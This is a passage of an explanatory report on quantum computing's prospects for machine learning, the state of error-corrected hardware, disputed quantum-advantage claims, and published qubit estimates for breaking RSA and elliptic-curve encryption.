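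The advantage would matter more for datasets too large to store, but a quantum computer would take a very long time to read them. In the linear-system task, the memory a classical computer needs and the number of samples a quantum computer needs both grow roughly in proportion to N. An exabyte of storage, which would fill a large data centre, holds 2.5 × 10¹⁷ four-byte numbers. At a million samples a second, a quantum computer would take about 8,000 years to process that many samples. Parallel processing might shorten this considerably, since the order of most of the operations doesn't matter.

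Quantum computers may be most useful for learning from instruments such as particle colliders and radio telescopes, which can produce data faster than anyone can store it. A quantum computer could learn from the data as it arrived, provided it could process it fast enough.

The tests are limited evidence. Nobody ran the method on a quantum computer, and 60-qubit circuits of the necessary length are too hard to simulate, so Zhao and colleagues solved the classification and dimension-reduction problems on classical hardware and relied on their theorems to show that the quantum method would reach the same solutions. They also gave every method as many samples and as much time as it needed. More sophisticated streaming methods improved the classical accuracy by up to 7 percentage points at intermediate memory sizes, but by only 0.2 points at the largest. The researchers left classical methods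 designed for particular datasets to future work. The theorems don't rule out such methods, because they apply to methods that must also handle specially constructed hard cases.

The classifiers are also far simpler than a frontier model. They are linear, which means they judge a review by adding up a weight for each word. No theorem in the study covers training a deep, non-linear network. Six of the seven authors, including Neven, list an affiliation with Google Quantum AI or the quantum computing company Oratomic. Other researchers can check the proofs, but these affiliations may be a reason for more caution about the claim that machine learning is now a "broad and natural domain of quantum advantage".

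### Trainable quantum circuits

Another approach replaces part of a neural network with a quantum circuit that has adjustable angles, called a variational or parameterised circuit. The computer encodes one data point in the qubits, applies a sequence of rotations, and measures the result. It repeats this many times to estimate the average output. A classical program then adjusts the angles to reduce the error. Because the circuit handles one data point at a time, it doesn't need a quantum memory for the whole dataset.

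For a single qubit that starts as |0⟩ and rotates by an angle θ, the average output is cos θ, counting a reading of 0 as +1 and a reading of 1 as −1. The gradient is −sin θ, and the computer can find it by running the same circuit at two shifted angles:

[cos(θ + 90°) − cos(θ − 90°)]/2 = −sin θ.

This is exact, but it takes two circuits for every angle, and the computer has to run each circuit many times. A classical network calculates the gradients for all its weights in a single backward pass. Kerenidis considers the usual quantum method impractical even for 100 qubits if the number of angles grows as the square of the number of qubits.

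A worse problem is that the gradients can become too small to measure. Suppose 50 qubits each rotate by their own angle, and the output is +1 if the number of 1s is even and −1 if it is odd. The average output is then the product of the cosines of the 50 angles. For random angles, the square of each cosine averages ½, and so does the square of the sine that replaces one of them in the gradient. The square of the gradient therefore averages 2⁻⁵⁰, and the gradient's typical size is about 3 × 10⁻⁸. Distinguishing it from random variation in the measurements would take about 10¹⁵ runs, or more than 30 years at a million runs per second.

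Researchers call this a barren plateau because the error looks flat almost everywhere, with no sign of which way to adjust the angles. It also affects generic circuits with entangled qubits, and it gets exponentially worse as the number of qubits grows.

Some circuits avoid barren plateaus by allowing only a restricted set of operations, so that the state can change in relatively few independent ways, which a classical computer can often track. Kerenidis gives the example of quantum convolutional networks, whose layered design was inspired by classical image-recognition networks. Researchers proved that these circuits have no exponential barren plateaus, and they did well in tests. Later work showed that classical computers can effectively simulate them, and that they had done well because the test datasets were easy in a way that suited them. A successful training run alone is therefore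 not evidence of a quantum advantage, though this doesn't prove that every trainable circuit is easy to simulate.

Kerenidis proposes a circuit that he argues is both trainable and hard to simulate. The circuit keeps the number of qubits that read 1 fixed at k, and it starts from a special state that makes the output hard to calculate classically. The average squared gradient shrinks only as k³/n⁵ for n qubits. With n = 250 and k = 100, and assuming a constant factor of about 1, a typical gradient would be about 0.001, which would take about a million runs to measure.

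That is far better than a barren plateau, but training would still be slow. Kerenidis's improved method needs 4kn different circuits for each training step, or 100,000 in this example. If each circuit is run a million times, at a million runs per second, one step would take more than a day. A classical network with a similar number of adjustable parameters takes a tiny fraction of a second per step.

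The evidence that the circuit is hard to simulate is stronger for larger k. Kerenidis estimates that a classical computer needs about 10¹⁵ operations per query at k = 100, and says that no commercial machine could answer queries at the required rate. But a language model that uses a trillion weights does about that many operations to generate 500 tokens. Each increase of two in k doubles the number of classical operations, so somewhat larger circuits would be much harder to simulate. Kerenidis acknowledges that theory can't show whether the functions these circuits learn are useful, and that finding out will require real data and hardware.

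Generative models learn to produce new examples that resemble their training data. *The Virtuous Cycle of Quantum-Classical Machine Learning* (Tomašev, McClean and Bausch, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Hsin-Yuan Huang and colleagues proved that some quantum generative models are both trainable and beyond the reach of classical computers, and demonstrated this experimentally. This shows that the conflict between training and quantum advantage isn't universal. But Zhao and colleagues, four of whom worked on the 2025 study, include it among the proposals they cite to support their remark that quantum speedups often rely on highly contrived problems.

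### Learning from quantum data

The advantages are clearer when the data are quantum states. A classical learner receives only measurement results, whereas a quantum computer can process each state before measuring only the relevant properties. Spiropulu and Neven cite a 2022 experiment in which a noisy quantum processor learned properties of quantum states from exponentially fewer examples than a classical learner would need. More computing power can't close this gap, because the information is missing from the classical learner's measurement results.

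*Evidence of Quantum Machine Learning Advantage with Tens of Noisy Qubits* (Danaci, Patel and colleagues, 2026) examined how well such an advantage would survive realistic errors. In the paper's task, each state is an equal superposition of all n-bit strings, and a hidden function determines the sign of each amplitude. The learner must choose a pair of strings and report whether their amplitudes have the same sign. Only certain pairs count, and the learner must work out which ones from labelled examples.

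The quantum learner finds the pairing rule during training, then applies a circuit that makes the paired amplitudes interfere, much as a single gate can distinguish |0⟩ + |1⟩ from |0⟩ − |1⟩. The other learner has to choose its measurements before learning the rule. Danaci and colleagues found that with 30 to 40 noisy qubits, this learner would need months or years of measurements to match the quantum learner, even with unlimited classical computing power.

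The researchers simulated up to 22 qubits and extrapolated the results to larger numbers. They used gate error rates similar to those of existing devices, but the quantum learner's accuracy wasn't necessarily high. According to their formula, if each of 40 qubits has a 10% chance of losing its energy before processing, the quantum learner is right only about 56% of the time even with a perfect circuit, compared with 50% for guessing. Errors in the circuit also eventually remove the advantage as the number of qubits grows.

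Danaci and colleagues call their task contrived, but researchers have run related experiments on real hardware. One used up to 55 trapped-ion qubits to demonstrate a quantum advantage in a sampling game. So there is good evidence that the basic effect is real, but little evidence yet that it helps with a practical problem.

The most likely practical use is in scientific instruments. Spiropulu and Neven suggest that arrays of quantum sensors could help detect axions, hypothetical particles that might make up dark matter, or record the products of particle collisions. Engineers would first need a reliable way to transfer quantum states from the sensor to the processor, and Google has recently funded research on this. An AI system for analysing such experiments might need quantum hardware. Text, photographs and computer code are classical data, so a language model would gain nothing from this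 approach.

### Training data from quantum computers

Quantum computers could also generate training data for classical models. In computational chemistry, researchers accurately calculate the properties of a limited number of molecules and train a model on the results. The model can then estimate the properties of other molecules much faster. Its accuracy depends on the calculations it was trained on, which are least reliable when many electrons strongly affect one another. Spiropulu and Neven argue that a quantum computer could provide better examples.

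One of Spiropulu and Neven's most persuasive cases is nuclear fusion. To model how fuel ignites, physicists need to know how a fast alpha particle slows down in a plasma at temperatures and pressures similar to those in Jupiter's core. Experiments under these conditions last nanoseconds at most, and Spiropulu and Neven estimate that a full second of data would cost hundreds of trillions of dollars. A simulation could provide this data instead, but they expect an accurate one to need a quantum computer.

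They also hope to improve models of protein structure. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting how proteins fold, learned from a database that took scientists fifty years to build. There is much less data on proteins attached to membranes or drugs. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, showed that the behaviour of nuclear spins can reveal the geometry of small organic molecules. A quantum computer might help interpret the more complicated signals from proteins, but this remains a proposal.

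Generating the data could take a long time. If one calculation took an hour, 10,000 training examples would take a quantum computer over a year. Better programs help. *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (2026), from Google, reports that AI agents improved simulations relevant to fusion, photochemistry and drug metabolism by factors of 12, 8 and 2.5. But according to Lupa.cz, even the improved simulations would need far more than the first fault-tolerant quantum computers will provide.

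### Could classical AI learn these systems first?

Many AI researchers think classical models can learn any pattern found in nature, according to theorist Robbie King's Quantum Frontiers essay *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* If they are right, quantum computers would be useful at most for producing training data, and perhaps not even for that.

King takes this possibility seriously. Physicists often study a system with a fixed number of adjustable quantities, such as temperature and pressure, and its properties usually change smoothly as these vary. A model can then learn from examples and predict the cases between them, even if each example was extremely hard to calculate. The quantum computer would then be needed only during training, and everyone could run the finished model on classical chips.

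Classical methods may also make some of the quantum data unnecessary. Kammerlander and colleagues point out that the lowest-energy states of molecules and materials often have little entanglement, so classical methods can describe them well. Classical methods have recently made progress even on FeMoco, long a standard example of a problem for quantum computers. FeMoco is the cluster of atoms where an enzyme turns nitrogen into ammonia. A quantum computer also needs a starting state close to the right answer, and researchers don't know whether it can prepare one efficiently for the molecules that matter most.

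Classical methods have more trouble with how quantum systems change over time, which is why Spiropulu and Neven emphasise these problems. But the measurable properties of a system may be predictable even when the full system is hard to simulate. Kammerlander and colleagues note that local properties often settle to predictable values after a while, and a classical model needs to learn only those values.

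King says that for AI to need a quantum computer for every prediction, nature would have to produce signals that are hard for any classical model to predict, even after training. He sets three conditions: a quantum computer must be able to calculate the signal efficiently; the result must be checkable, at least with another quantum computer; and the signal must be hard to calculate classically for typical settings of the system, not just rare ones. The number of settings must also grow with the size of the system, because otherwise a model could learn from examples and infer the rest.

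The best candidate so far is the out-of-time-order correlator. To measure it, a quantum computer runs a system forwards, disturbs it, runs it backwards, and checks how far the disturbance has spread. The result is easy to predict before the disturbance reaches the measured location and after it has passed, but can be very hard to predict in between. Google measured a more complex version on 65 qubits, and Kammerlander and colleagues accept this as a quantum advantage over known classical methods. It is also the only simulation task in their survey with specific hard cases.

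Spiropulu and Neven call this kind of calculation the first "AI-relevant" one in which a quantum computer outperformed classical supercomputers. That is generous, because Google's experiment used random circuits rather than a molecule or material that researchers wanted to understand. Kammerlander and colleagues say researchers still have to find cases that matter outside quantum computing, perhaps in analyzing molecules by nuclear magnetic resonance. Until they do, it is reasonable to expect quantum computers to help AI mainly by supplying data for particular areas of physics and chemistry. Even there, quantum computers will have to compete with classical methods that are still improving.

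## How close is a large error-corrected quantum computer?

Nobody has built a fault-tolerant quantum computer that can run a long program. In late 2026, the best logical qubit could store information with about one error per 200,000 rounds of error checks. A program that needed a billion rounds would therefore have about 5,000 errors. Several companies say they will close much of this gap by 2029.

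### Why qubit counts mislead

The error rate of a quantum computer's two-qubit gates is a better guide to its quality than its number of physical qubits, which news reports often use to rank machines. Neutral-atom arrays have the most physical qubits, some with thousands, but the best logical qubit so far is on a machine with only 98. Extra qubits don't help much if the gates fail too often, and faster gates just produce the same errors sooner. Two-qubit gates are the ones to compare because they usually fail more often than single-qubit gates.

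Counts of logical qubits can be misleading too. In September 2026 Infleqtion, which builds neutral-atom computers, ran 30 logical qubits on 80 atoms. But Ivezic (2026), in *Infleqtion 30 Logical Qubits Rely on Error Detection*, points out that the code had a distance of only 2. The distance is the smallest number of physical errors that can turn one valid encoded state into another without any check detecting them. A distance-5 code can correct any two errors and a distance-7 code any three, but a distance-2 code can only detect a single error, and the operators then have to discard the run.

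Discarding runs that fail an error check works for short programs, but the share of runs that pass shrinks exponentially as programs get longer. In an experiment on an IBM chip, Martiel, Chung and colleagues kept about one run in 2,600 (*Sampling hard circuits with verifiably high fidelity*, 2026). At the same error rates, a program twice as long would pass all its checks about once in seven million runs.

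Gate counts also need careful interpretation, because some gates are much harder to run than others. Error-correcting codes can handle a family called the Clifford gates with fairly little overhead, but a classical computer can efficiently simulate any circuit made only of these. To do more, a quantum computer needs gates such as the T gate or the Toffoli gate, which use specially prepared "magic states". These gates are presumably what IBM means by "hard operations". According to The Vanguard USA's *IBM, ORNL and AMD launch quantum error-correction platform* (2026), IBM has run experiments with up to 70 logical qubits and 438 hard operations. The US Department of Energy's target for late 2028 is 100 logical qubits and 100,000 hard operations.

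Once results are reliable, speed matters, and it depends partly on how quickly a classical computer can decode errors. *Real Time Error Correction at Increased Scale* (Quantinuum, 2026) describes a test in which Nvidia GPUs decoded errors fast enough to keep up with Helios, Quantinuum's trapped-ion computer. A new benchmark called QUOPS measures the largest circuit a machine can run successfully and how fast it runs circuits of that size. Quantinuum reports that Helios ran much larger circuits than Google's Willow and IBM's Boston, but that those two superconducting machines ran smaller circuits faster. Calculating FeMoco's lowest energy within five days would require circuits about 100,000 times larger than today's machines can run without error correction.

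### The error-correction threshold and Willow

How much a larger code helps depends on how far the physical error rate, p, is below the code's threshold. A code with an odd distance d can fail when (d + 1)/2 physical errors happen close together, so the logical error rate is roughly proportional to

(p/p_threshold)^((d+1)/2).

Increasing the distance by 2 multiplies the logical error rate by another p/p_threshold. Each increase therefore halves the logical error rate if p is half the threshold, but doubles it if p is twice the threshold. Researchers use Λ (lambda) for the factor by which the logical error rate falls at each step, so Λ must be greater than 1 for a larger code to reduce errors.

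Google Quantum AI barely achieved this in 2022. *Suppressing quantum errors by scaling a surface code logical qubit* reported an error rate of 3.028% per round at distance 3 and 2.914% at distance 5, a Λ of about 1.04. Two years later, *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* reported a Λ of 2.14 across distances 3, 5 and 7 on Google's new Willow processor. At distance 7, the error rate was 0.143% per round, and the logical qubit lasted 2.4 times as long as its best physical qubit.

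A surface code of distance d needs 2d² − 1 physical qubits, or 97 for distance 7. (Google used four more to deal with leakage, in which a qubit leaves its two computing states.) If Λ stayed at 2.14, an error rate of one in ten billion rounds would require a distance of 51, or about 5,200 physical qubits per logical qubit.

Google also searched for rarer problems that could spoil this extrapolation. It used repetition codes, which protect against only one type of error at a time and so reach very low error rates with few qubits. The error rate fell exponentially up to a distance of about 15, then levelled off at around one error per ten billion rounds. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit roughly 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the researchers didn't know why. On an earlier Google processor, a different kind of burst had struck about every ten seconds, and the company largely eliminated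 it by redesigning part of the circuit. Google may be able to fix the hourly bursts too, but some useful programs would run for days, and the bursts could ruin them.

### The Helios result

Helios stores its qubits in barium ions, which it can move so that any two can interact. Lavasani, Reed and colleagues (2026), in *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold*, used this freedom to run a colour code, which makes Clifford gates particularly simple. In each run they prepared a logical state, ran 20 rounds of checks, and read the state out to see whether it had survived.

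| Code distance | Physical qubits | Runs | Failures | Errors per million rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13 | 15,840 | 178 | 550 |
| 5 | 37 | 21,600 | 17 | 38 |
| 7 | 73 | 29,000 | 3 | 5 |

Errors on Helios fell about twelvefold with each increase in distance, compared with about twofold on Willow. Live Science's *'A new record in quantum error correction'* compares Helios's 5 errors per million rounds with 772 for Willow. Google's 2024 figure of 0.143% is 1,430 per million, so the 772 presumably comes from a later experiment. Helios's error rate is far below both figures. But its result at distance 7 is based on three failures in 580,000 rounds, so the true rate could easily be anywhere from 3 to 9 per million.

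If errors kept falling twelvefold, Helios's code would reach one error in ten billion rounds at distance 17, using about 430 physical qubits per logical qubit, a twelfth as many as Willow would need. Quantinuum estimates that 100 logical qubits would take about 30,000 physical qubits on a future trapped-ion machine, compared with 900,000 on a competing superconducting one. These calculations extrapolate far beyond the distances anyone has tested.

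Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories was more cautious, telling Live Science that a scaled-up version could be reliable enough with fewer than a million physical qubits. He took no part in the experiment, though he has published with Quantinuum's researchers before. Sandia is not a complete outsider either. It measured Helios's basic performance for an earlier *Nature* paper and, according to Sandia Lab News (2026), helps Quantinuum design and test components.

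The figure of 5 errors per million is for stored information, but a computer also has to operate on that information. Lavasani and colleagues therefore ran random sequences of up to 209 two-qubit Clifford operations. The error rate per operation was 0.095% without encoding, 0.07% at distance 3 and 0.007% at distance 5. Helios doesn't have enough qubits to run this test at distance 7. The results are good evidence that error correction can protect operations as well as memory, but the test didn't include the harder non-Clifford gates that make a quantum computer difficult to simulate.

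Lavasani and colleagues say the next step is to show that magic states for their code also improve with distance. They decoded the errors after the experiment, but a program with hard gates needs decoding as it runs because later operations depend on the results. These parts exist separately. Quantinuum prepared good magic states in 2025, and Google published a new method of preparing them on Willow in October 2026. Quantinuum says the challenge now is to combine error correction, magic states and real-time control in longer computations.

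### Superconductors, ions and atoms

The most advanced machines use superconducting circuits, trapped ions or neutral atoms.

| Type of qubit | Time per round of checks | Notable result in 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superconducting circuits | About a microsecond | Operations between two distance-3 logical qubits | Large codes, because errors fall slowly with distance |
| Trapped ions | Several milliseconds | Distance-7 memory with about 5 errors per million rounds | Low speed and few qubits |
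| Neutral atoms | About a millisecond | 30 logical qubits, with error detection only | Less accurate gates and lost atoms |

At 1.1 microseconds per round of error correction, Willow would finish a billion rounds in 18 minutes, while an ion machine at 5 milliseconds per round would take almost two months. Preskill notes in Quantum Frontiers that machines with movable qubits can partly make up for slower rounds, because they need fewer rounds for each logical gate and can use codes with fewer physical qubits per logical qubit.

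Superconducting qubits stay fixed on a chip and usually interact only with their neighbours. In *A superconducting surface-code processor with lattice-surgery logical operations* (2026), researchers entangled two logical qubits by temporarily merging their codes, ran a small algorithm, and used magic states to perform rotations that Clifford gates can't. They still have to test whether these operations improve at larger code distances. IBM wants to use a more compact code that needs connections between distant qubits. According to IBM's *Hardware for useful quantum computing*, the wiring layer for these connections is still in development.

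Ion machines have the most accurate gates, with an average error of 0.079% for two-qubit gates on Helios, and they are improving quickly. A month before the colour-code result, *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions* (Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues, 2026) reported storing two logical qubits in a block of 20 data qubits. Quantum Computing Report called its error rate of 46 per million a world record. The compact code needed far fewer ions per logical qubit, but the larger colour code had a much lower error rate. Quantinuum now has to scale from 98 ions to tens of thousands without slowing down an already slow machine.

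Neutral atoms are the easiest to assemble in large numbers. Laser beams hold each atom in place, but atoms sometimes escape, which has limited the length of computations. Preskill says neutral-atom machines need better gates and a way to keep replacing lost atoms during a long run. He also points out that they have improved quickly, since researchers first ran programmable circuits on them only a few years ago.

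Two other designs have attracted a lot of money. PsiQuantum uses photons. They travel easily through optical fibre, and the hardware for them can be made with existing chip-manufacturing methods, but photons get lost and barely interact with one another. Microsoft is trying to build topological qubits, which would store information in a collective state of a material, where local noise couldn't easily disturb it. This could greatly reduce the need for error correction, but physicists have disputed whether Microsoft's devices contain such qubits.

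### What the roadmaps promise

IBM plans to deliver Starling, its first fault-tolerant computer, in 2029, with 200 logical qubits. To run the planned 100 million gates with less than one error on average, Starling will need an error rate below one in 100 million per gate. The encoded gates on Helios have an error rate about 7,000 times that. IBM's next planned machine, Blue Jay, should have 2,000 logical qubits and run a billion gates in 2033 or later. Only Blue Jay would reach the low end of what Preskill thinks is needed for a wide range of applications.

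The steps before Starling are easier to check. IBM promised a module called Kookaburra, which combines a memory with a logical processor, for 2026, and several linked fault-tolerant modules by 2028. IBM has changed these plans before. In its 2022 roadmap, Kookaburra was a computer with more than 4,000 physical qubits, due in 2025. The new version is much smaller but includes the parts needed for error correction, so the change was probably sensible. Still, it shows that both the design and the date of a machine on the roadmap can change. In October 2026, IBM said it was still on course for 2029.

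Quantinuum also promises a fault-tolerant computer, called Apollo, for 2029. Other companies still advertise physical qubit counts. Jacobs's *Quantum computing made measurable progress toward real-world use in 2025* reports that QuantWare expected its first 10,000-qubit superconducting systems within two and a half years of December 2025, and that QuEra expected a similar number of neutral atoms within one year.

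The most ambitious promise is for useful error-corrected quantum computing by 2028. Ars Technica's *Sooner than expected?* (2026) reported in June on an announcement that it could arrive by then, but added that many people in the field expect to wait five to ten years.

Aaronson wrote in December 2025 that the year's results had made him take some of these roadmaps more seriously, including those of Google, Quantinuum, QuEra and PsiQuantum for 2028 or 2029. But he distinguishes companies that are trying to solve the technical problems from those that mainly sell investors and governments a story about revolutionising optimisation, machine learning and finance, and he sees almost no overlap between the two groups.

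### DARPA's assessment

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs the best outside check on these promises. Its Quantum Benchmarking Initiative began in 2024 to determine whether anyone can, by 2033, build a quantum computer whose results are worth more than the machine costs. Companies first describe a complete design, then give a detailed plan for building it, including the risks. In the final stage, Stage C, government experts test whether the hardware works as planned. Network World's *Federal quantum bet grows with DARPA's $125 million PsiQuantum award* gives the maximum awards for the three stages as $1 million, $15 million and $300 million.

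DARPA has become more optimistic. In December 2025 Joe Altepeter, who then ran the programme, said it was "more likely than not" that someone would build an industrially useful quantum computer, a conclusion he hadn't expected to reach by then. His team had found "huge obstacles" for every design but none that ruled out success. Altepeter's successor, Micah Stoutimore, said in March 2026 that such a machine now seemed likely by 2033 (Collins, 2026, *DARPA Launches New QBI Solicitation to Evaluate Utility-Scale Quantum Computing Concepts*).

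In October, DARPA admitted Atom Computing, Diraq, IBM and IonQ to Stage C, where they joined Microsoft and PsiQuantum (The Vanguard USA, *DARPA adds four teams to final stage of quantum benchmarking*). Quantinuum and QuEra were not among them, although both had been listed in Stage B (Smith, 2025, *DARPA Advances 11 Companies to Next Quantum Benchmarking Initiative Phase*). Their absence may mean little, since DARPA expects more companies to follow and says it isn't running a competition.

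DARPA's judgement deserves more weight than a company's because its evaluators have seen confidential plans from many rivals and don't sell quantum computers. But they had mostly assessed plans by October. The target is also partly economic, so a machine could work perfectly and still miss it if nobody found enough valuable uses.

### Disputed claims of quantum advantage

Companies also point to calculations that their machines have done and classical computers supposedly can't. Several of these claims haven't lasted. In 2019, Google's 53-qubit processor took 200 seconds to sample the output of a random circuit, a task for which the best classical estimate was 10,000 years. *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (Qiu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) describes how classical methods caught up. Other researchers soon estimated that a supercomputer could do the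 task in two and a half days. Better algorithms then cut the time to days on a small cluster of GPUs, then hours, then minutes, and finally produced better samples than Google's in less time than the experiment had taken. Classical methods have also reproduced photonic experiments and a 127-qubit simulation of magnetic spins.

The experiment by Martiel and colleagues, from IBM, the University of Chicago and elsewhere, was supposed to be more convincing because it addressed the problem that a classical computer can't check the output of a circuit too hard for it to simulate. The team started with a Clifford circuit, whose accuracy they could measure, and added T gates only where they wouldn't affect the circuit's error checks. The checks then worked just as well on the resulting hard circuit. When IBM and the university announced the result in July 2026, they said the field was "firmly in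 the quantum advantage era".

Other researchers soon simulated the first version, whose qubits formed a line, in about 159 GPU-hours. Martiel and colleagues then joined the ends into a ring and published a 64-qubit circuit with 314 T gates. They acknowledged that better methods would probably make this circuit faster to simulate classically too. In November, Qiu and colleagues took 864 seconds on eight GPUs to produce as many samples as IBM's chip produced in 870 seconds. The GPU samples were also better, with a fidelity (closeness to the ideal quantum state, where 1 is perfect) of at least 0.908, compared with at least 0.349 for the chip.

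Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the error checks. The T gates had to go where the checks couldn't detect them, and there were few such places early in the circuit. Only one of the 314 T gates was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers, and late T gates make a circuit only slightly harder to simulate.

They also simulated a related 70-qubit circuit for which the experimenters had estimated classical times of up to 10²⁵ seconds. Half of its output bits turned out to be fair coin flips, so the program could choose those at random and store only the 2³⁵ amplitudes for the other half, instead of 2⁷⁰, which takes 256 GiB of memory. At 90 qubits the same method would need about a thousand times as much memory, so a somewhat larger experiment could still be impractical to simulate this way.

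IBM's website lists quantum advantage among the promises it kept in 2026, but that claim is now hard to defend on the basis of these two circuits. Some other claims have held up so far, including Google's 65-qubit measurement of how a disturbance spreads. Quantinuum says its Helios machine can also run circuits beyond the practical reach of known classical methods, but the company concedes that no machine without error correction has a widely accepted advantage on a real industrial problem.

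The defeats are weak evidence against the hardware. IBM's chip ran its circuit about as accurately as the team said, but the task was easier for a classical computer than estimated.

### Could scaling still fail?

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, has argued for about two decades that large quantum computers will never work. He accepts quantum mechanics but expects noise in real devices to keep error correction from making logical qubits good enough. If he is right, Λ should stop improving or errors should level off well before the machines become useful.

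Aaronson finds this harder to believe with each new experiment, and says he now hardly wonders whether Kalai was right. He used to say that scalable quantum computing wasn't imminent and now says that it plausibly is, because, he explains, the technology has changed more than his views have. He has always been confident in the theory and unsure how many years it would take to build the machines. In late 2025 he told New Scientist, as Jacobs reports, that all the key hardware components seemed to be more or less in place at roughly the required accuracy, perhaps for the first time, but that "enormous questions" about engineering remained.

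Craig Gidney, who works on error correction at Google, is also optimistic, but he argued in a comment on Aaronson's blog that existing experiments are not a strong test of Kalai's view. Willow's distance-7 memory fails about once in 700 rounds, so ordinary failures would hide an unknown effect that caused one extra failure in a million rounds. Google found its hourly error bursts only because its repetition codes had so few other errors.

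Gidney will declare victory over the sceptics when a logical qubit has about one error in 10¹² Clifford operations, since any unexpected failure would then be obvious. He thinks there is a better than 90% chance that at least one group will achieve this before 2030. The error rate of the encoded gates on Helios is about 70 million times higher. If each increase in code distance kept cutting errors twelvefold, seven or eight more increases would be enough, but the test could be slow. At one operation per round, a single superconducting logical qubit would need about 13 days for 10¹² operations. An ion-based one, at 5 milliseconds per round, would need almost 160 years, so Quantinuum would have to test many logical qubits in parallel or estimate the error rate indirectly.

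## How large a machine would break today's encryption?

Published estimates of how many physical qubits a quantum computer would need to break RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography range from about 10,000 to 20 million, all calculated for machines that nobody has built. The range is wide because researchers make different assumptions about the hardware, consider two kinds of key, and allow anything from a few minutes to a couple of years for the calculation.

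### How researchers build an estimate

Pappalardo, Goudarzi and colleagues (2026), in *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, describe an estimate as a series of layers. The first is the algorithm in mathematical form. The second is a circuit of logical qubits and gates, which is the same for every type of hardware. The third gives each physical qubit a job at each moment, which lets researchers calculate the machine's size and running time.

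Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million*, works through all three layers for RSA-2048, whose keys are numbers of about 617 digits. His circuit needs about 1,400 logical qubits and 6.5 billion Toffoli gates. He assumes a square grid of superconducting qubits, each connected only to its neighbours, with one error per thousand gates. A round of error checks takes one microsecond, and the control system takes 10 microseconds to react to a measurement. He then calculates the physical requirements roughly as follows:

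1. One run lasts about 12 hours, or 43 billion rounds of checks. With up to 1,600 logical qubits, including working space, there are about 7 × 10¹³ opportunities for a logical error. An error rate of 10⁻¹⁵ per qubit per round gives the run a 93% chance of having none.
2. At the assumed physical error rate, a surface code of distance 25 is good enough. It uses 1,352 physical qubits for each logical qubit. Idle logical qubits can be stored more densely, at 430 physical qubits each.
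3. The 1,280 idle logical qubits take up 550,400 physical qubits and the 131 active ones take up 177,112. Another 170,352 prepare magic states and provide working space. The total is 897,864.
4. The machine can supply a magic state for a Toffoli gate every 25 microseconds, so the gates alone take about 45 hours. Other operations increase this considerably. Each run reveals only part of the answer, so the computer needs about nine successful runs, which take about five days including failures.

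Gidney rounds these figures up to a million qubits and a week, in case he has overlooked something.

The second step depends heavily on the physical error rate. If errors fell only as fast with code distance as they did on Google's Willow chip, a distance-25 logical qubit would still have about 1.5 errors per million rounds, over a billion times too many. Even a million qubits would therefore not be enough if they were only as good as Willow's were in 2024.

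### From 20 million qubits to under one million

In 2019, Gidney and Ekerå estimated in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours* that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. Gidney made the same hardware assumptions in his lower 2025 estimate, so the reduction came entirely from better methods.

One of these methods saves logical qubits. The 2019 algorithm needed about 6,200 of them because it kept whole 2,048-bit numbers in quantum memory. The new algorithm works with many small remainders and calculates only an approximate result, which is enough to find the repetition that Shor's algorithm looks for. The other two methods save physical qubits. Dense storage reduces the space that idle logical qubits take up, and a more efficient way of preparing magic states shrinks the areas that produce them to about a tenth of their previous size. *Optimized Point Addition Circuits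 for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (Schrottenloher, 2026) attributes a factor of four to the better algorithm and the remaining factor of about five to the better physical design.

The smaller machine takes much longer, though. The 2019 design would have finished in eight hours, using 160 million qubit-hours (the number of qubits multiplied by the running time). Gidney's design would use about 107 million. Total qubit-hours therefore fell by only a third, and most of the 20-fold reduction in qubits comes from running the machine for longer. This exchange still matters a lot, because it could make the machine small enough to build, and a spy agency could easily wait a week for an important key.

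Gidney sees no way to cut the number of qubits by another factor of ten without changing the hardware assumptions. Lower estimates change those assumptions. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) puts the requirement at under 100,000 physical qubits running for about a month, with the same physical error rate that Gidney assumes. It uses codes that pack logical qubits more tightly, but each physical qubit must connect to ten others, some far away. According to Google's researchers, these codes also lack efficient decoders and have not been extensively simulated.

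Pappalardo and colleagues' estimate is lower still, at 22,593 qubits running for just over three days. They assume cat qubits, a superconducting design that makes flips between 0 and 1 very rare, so the error-correcting code mainly has to fix sign errors. Their calculation requires a qubit to go about 100 years without a flip, far longer than any time measured so far. If a qubit could go only an hour without one, the machine would need about 45,000 qubits. Most of the team works for Alice & Bob, a company that builds cat qubits.

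### Google's estimate for elliptic curves

Elliptic-curve keys are much shorter than RSA keys because the best classical attacks on them are slower, so 256 bits are enough for strong classical security. Their short length makes them more vulnerable to a quantum computer, because the qubits and operations that Shor's algorithm needs depend mainly on the length of the key.

In March 2026, Google Quantum AI published new figures for breaking the 256-bit elliptic curve used by Bitcoin and Ethereum. In *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities*, Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) say they have two circuits. One needs fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million Toffoli gates, and the other fewer than 1,450 logical qubits and 70 million Toffoli gates. One earlier design needed about 1,100 logical qubits but more than 100 billion Toffoli gates. Another needed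 about 200 million gates but more than twice as many logical qubits.

For the physical machine, Babbush and colleagues make assumptions similar to Gidney's and arrive at fewer than 500,000 qubits. They describe this machine as a scaled-up version of processors that Google has already demonstrated, although it would also need lower logical error rates than Willow achieved in 2024. They allow 15 microseconds per Toffoli gate, consisting of the 10-microsecond reaction time and a 50% margin. The two circuits then take

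- 70 million × 15 microseconds ≈ 18 minutes;
- 90 million × 15 microseconds ≈ 23 minutes.

(The older estimate of 170 microseconds per gate was for a machine that prepared one magic state at a time. Here, about 25,000 physical qubits would prepare them in parallel by a cheaper method.)

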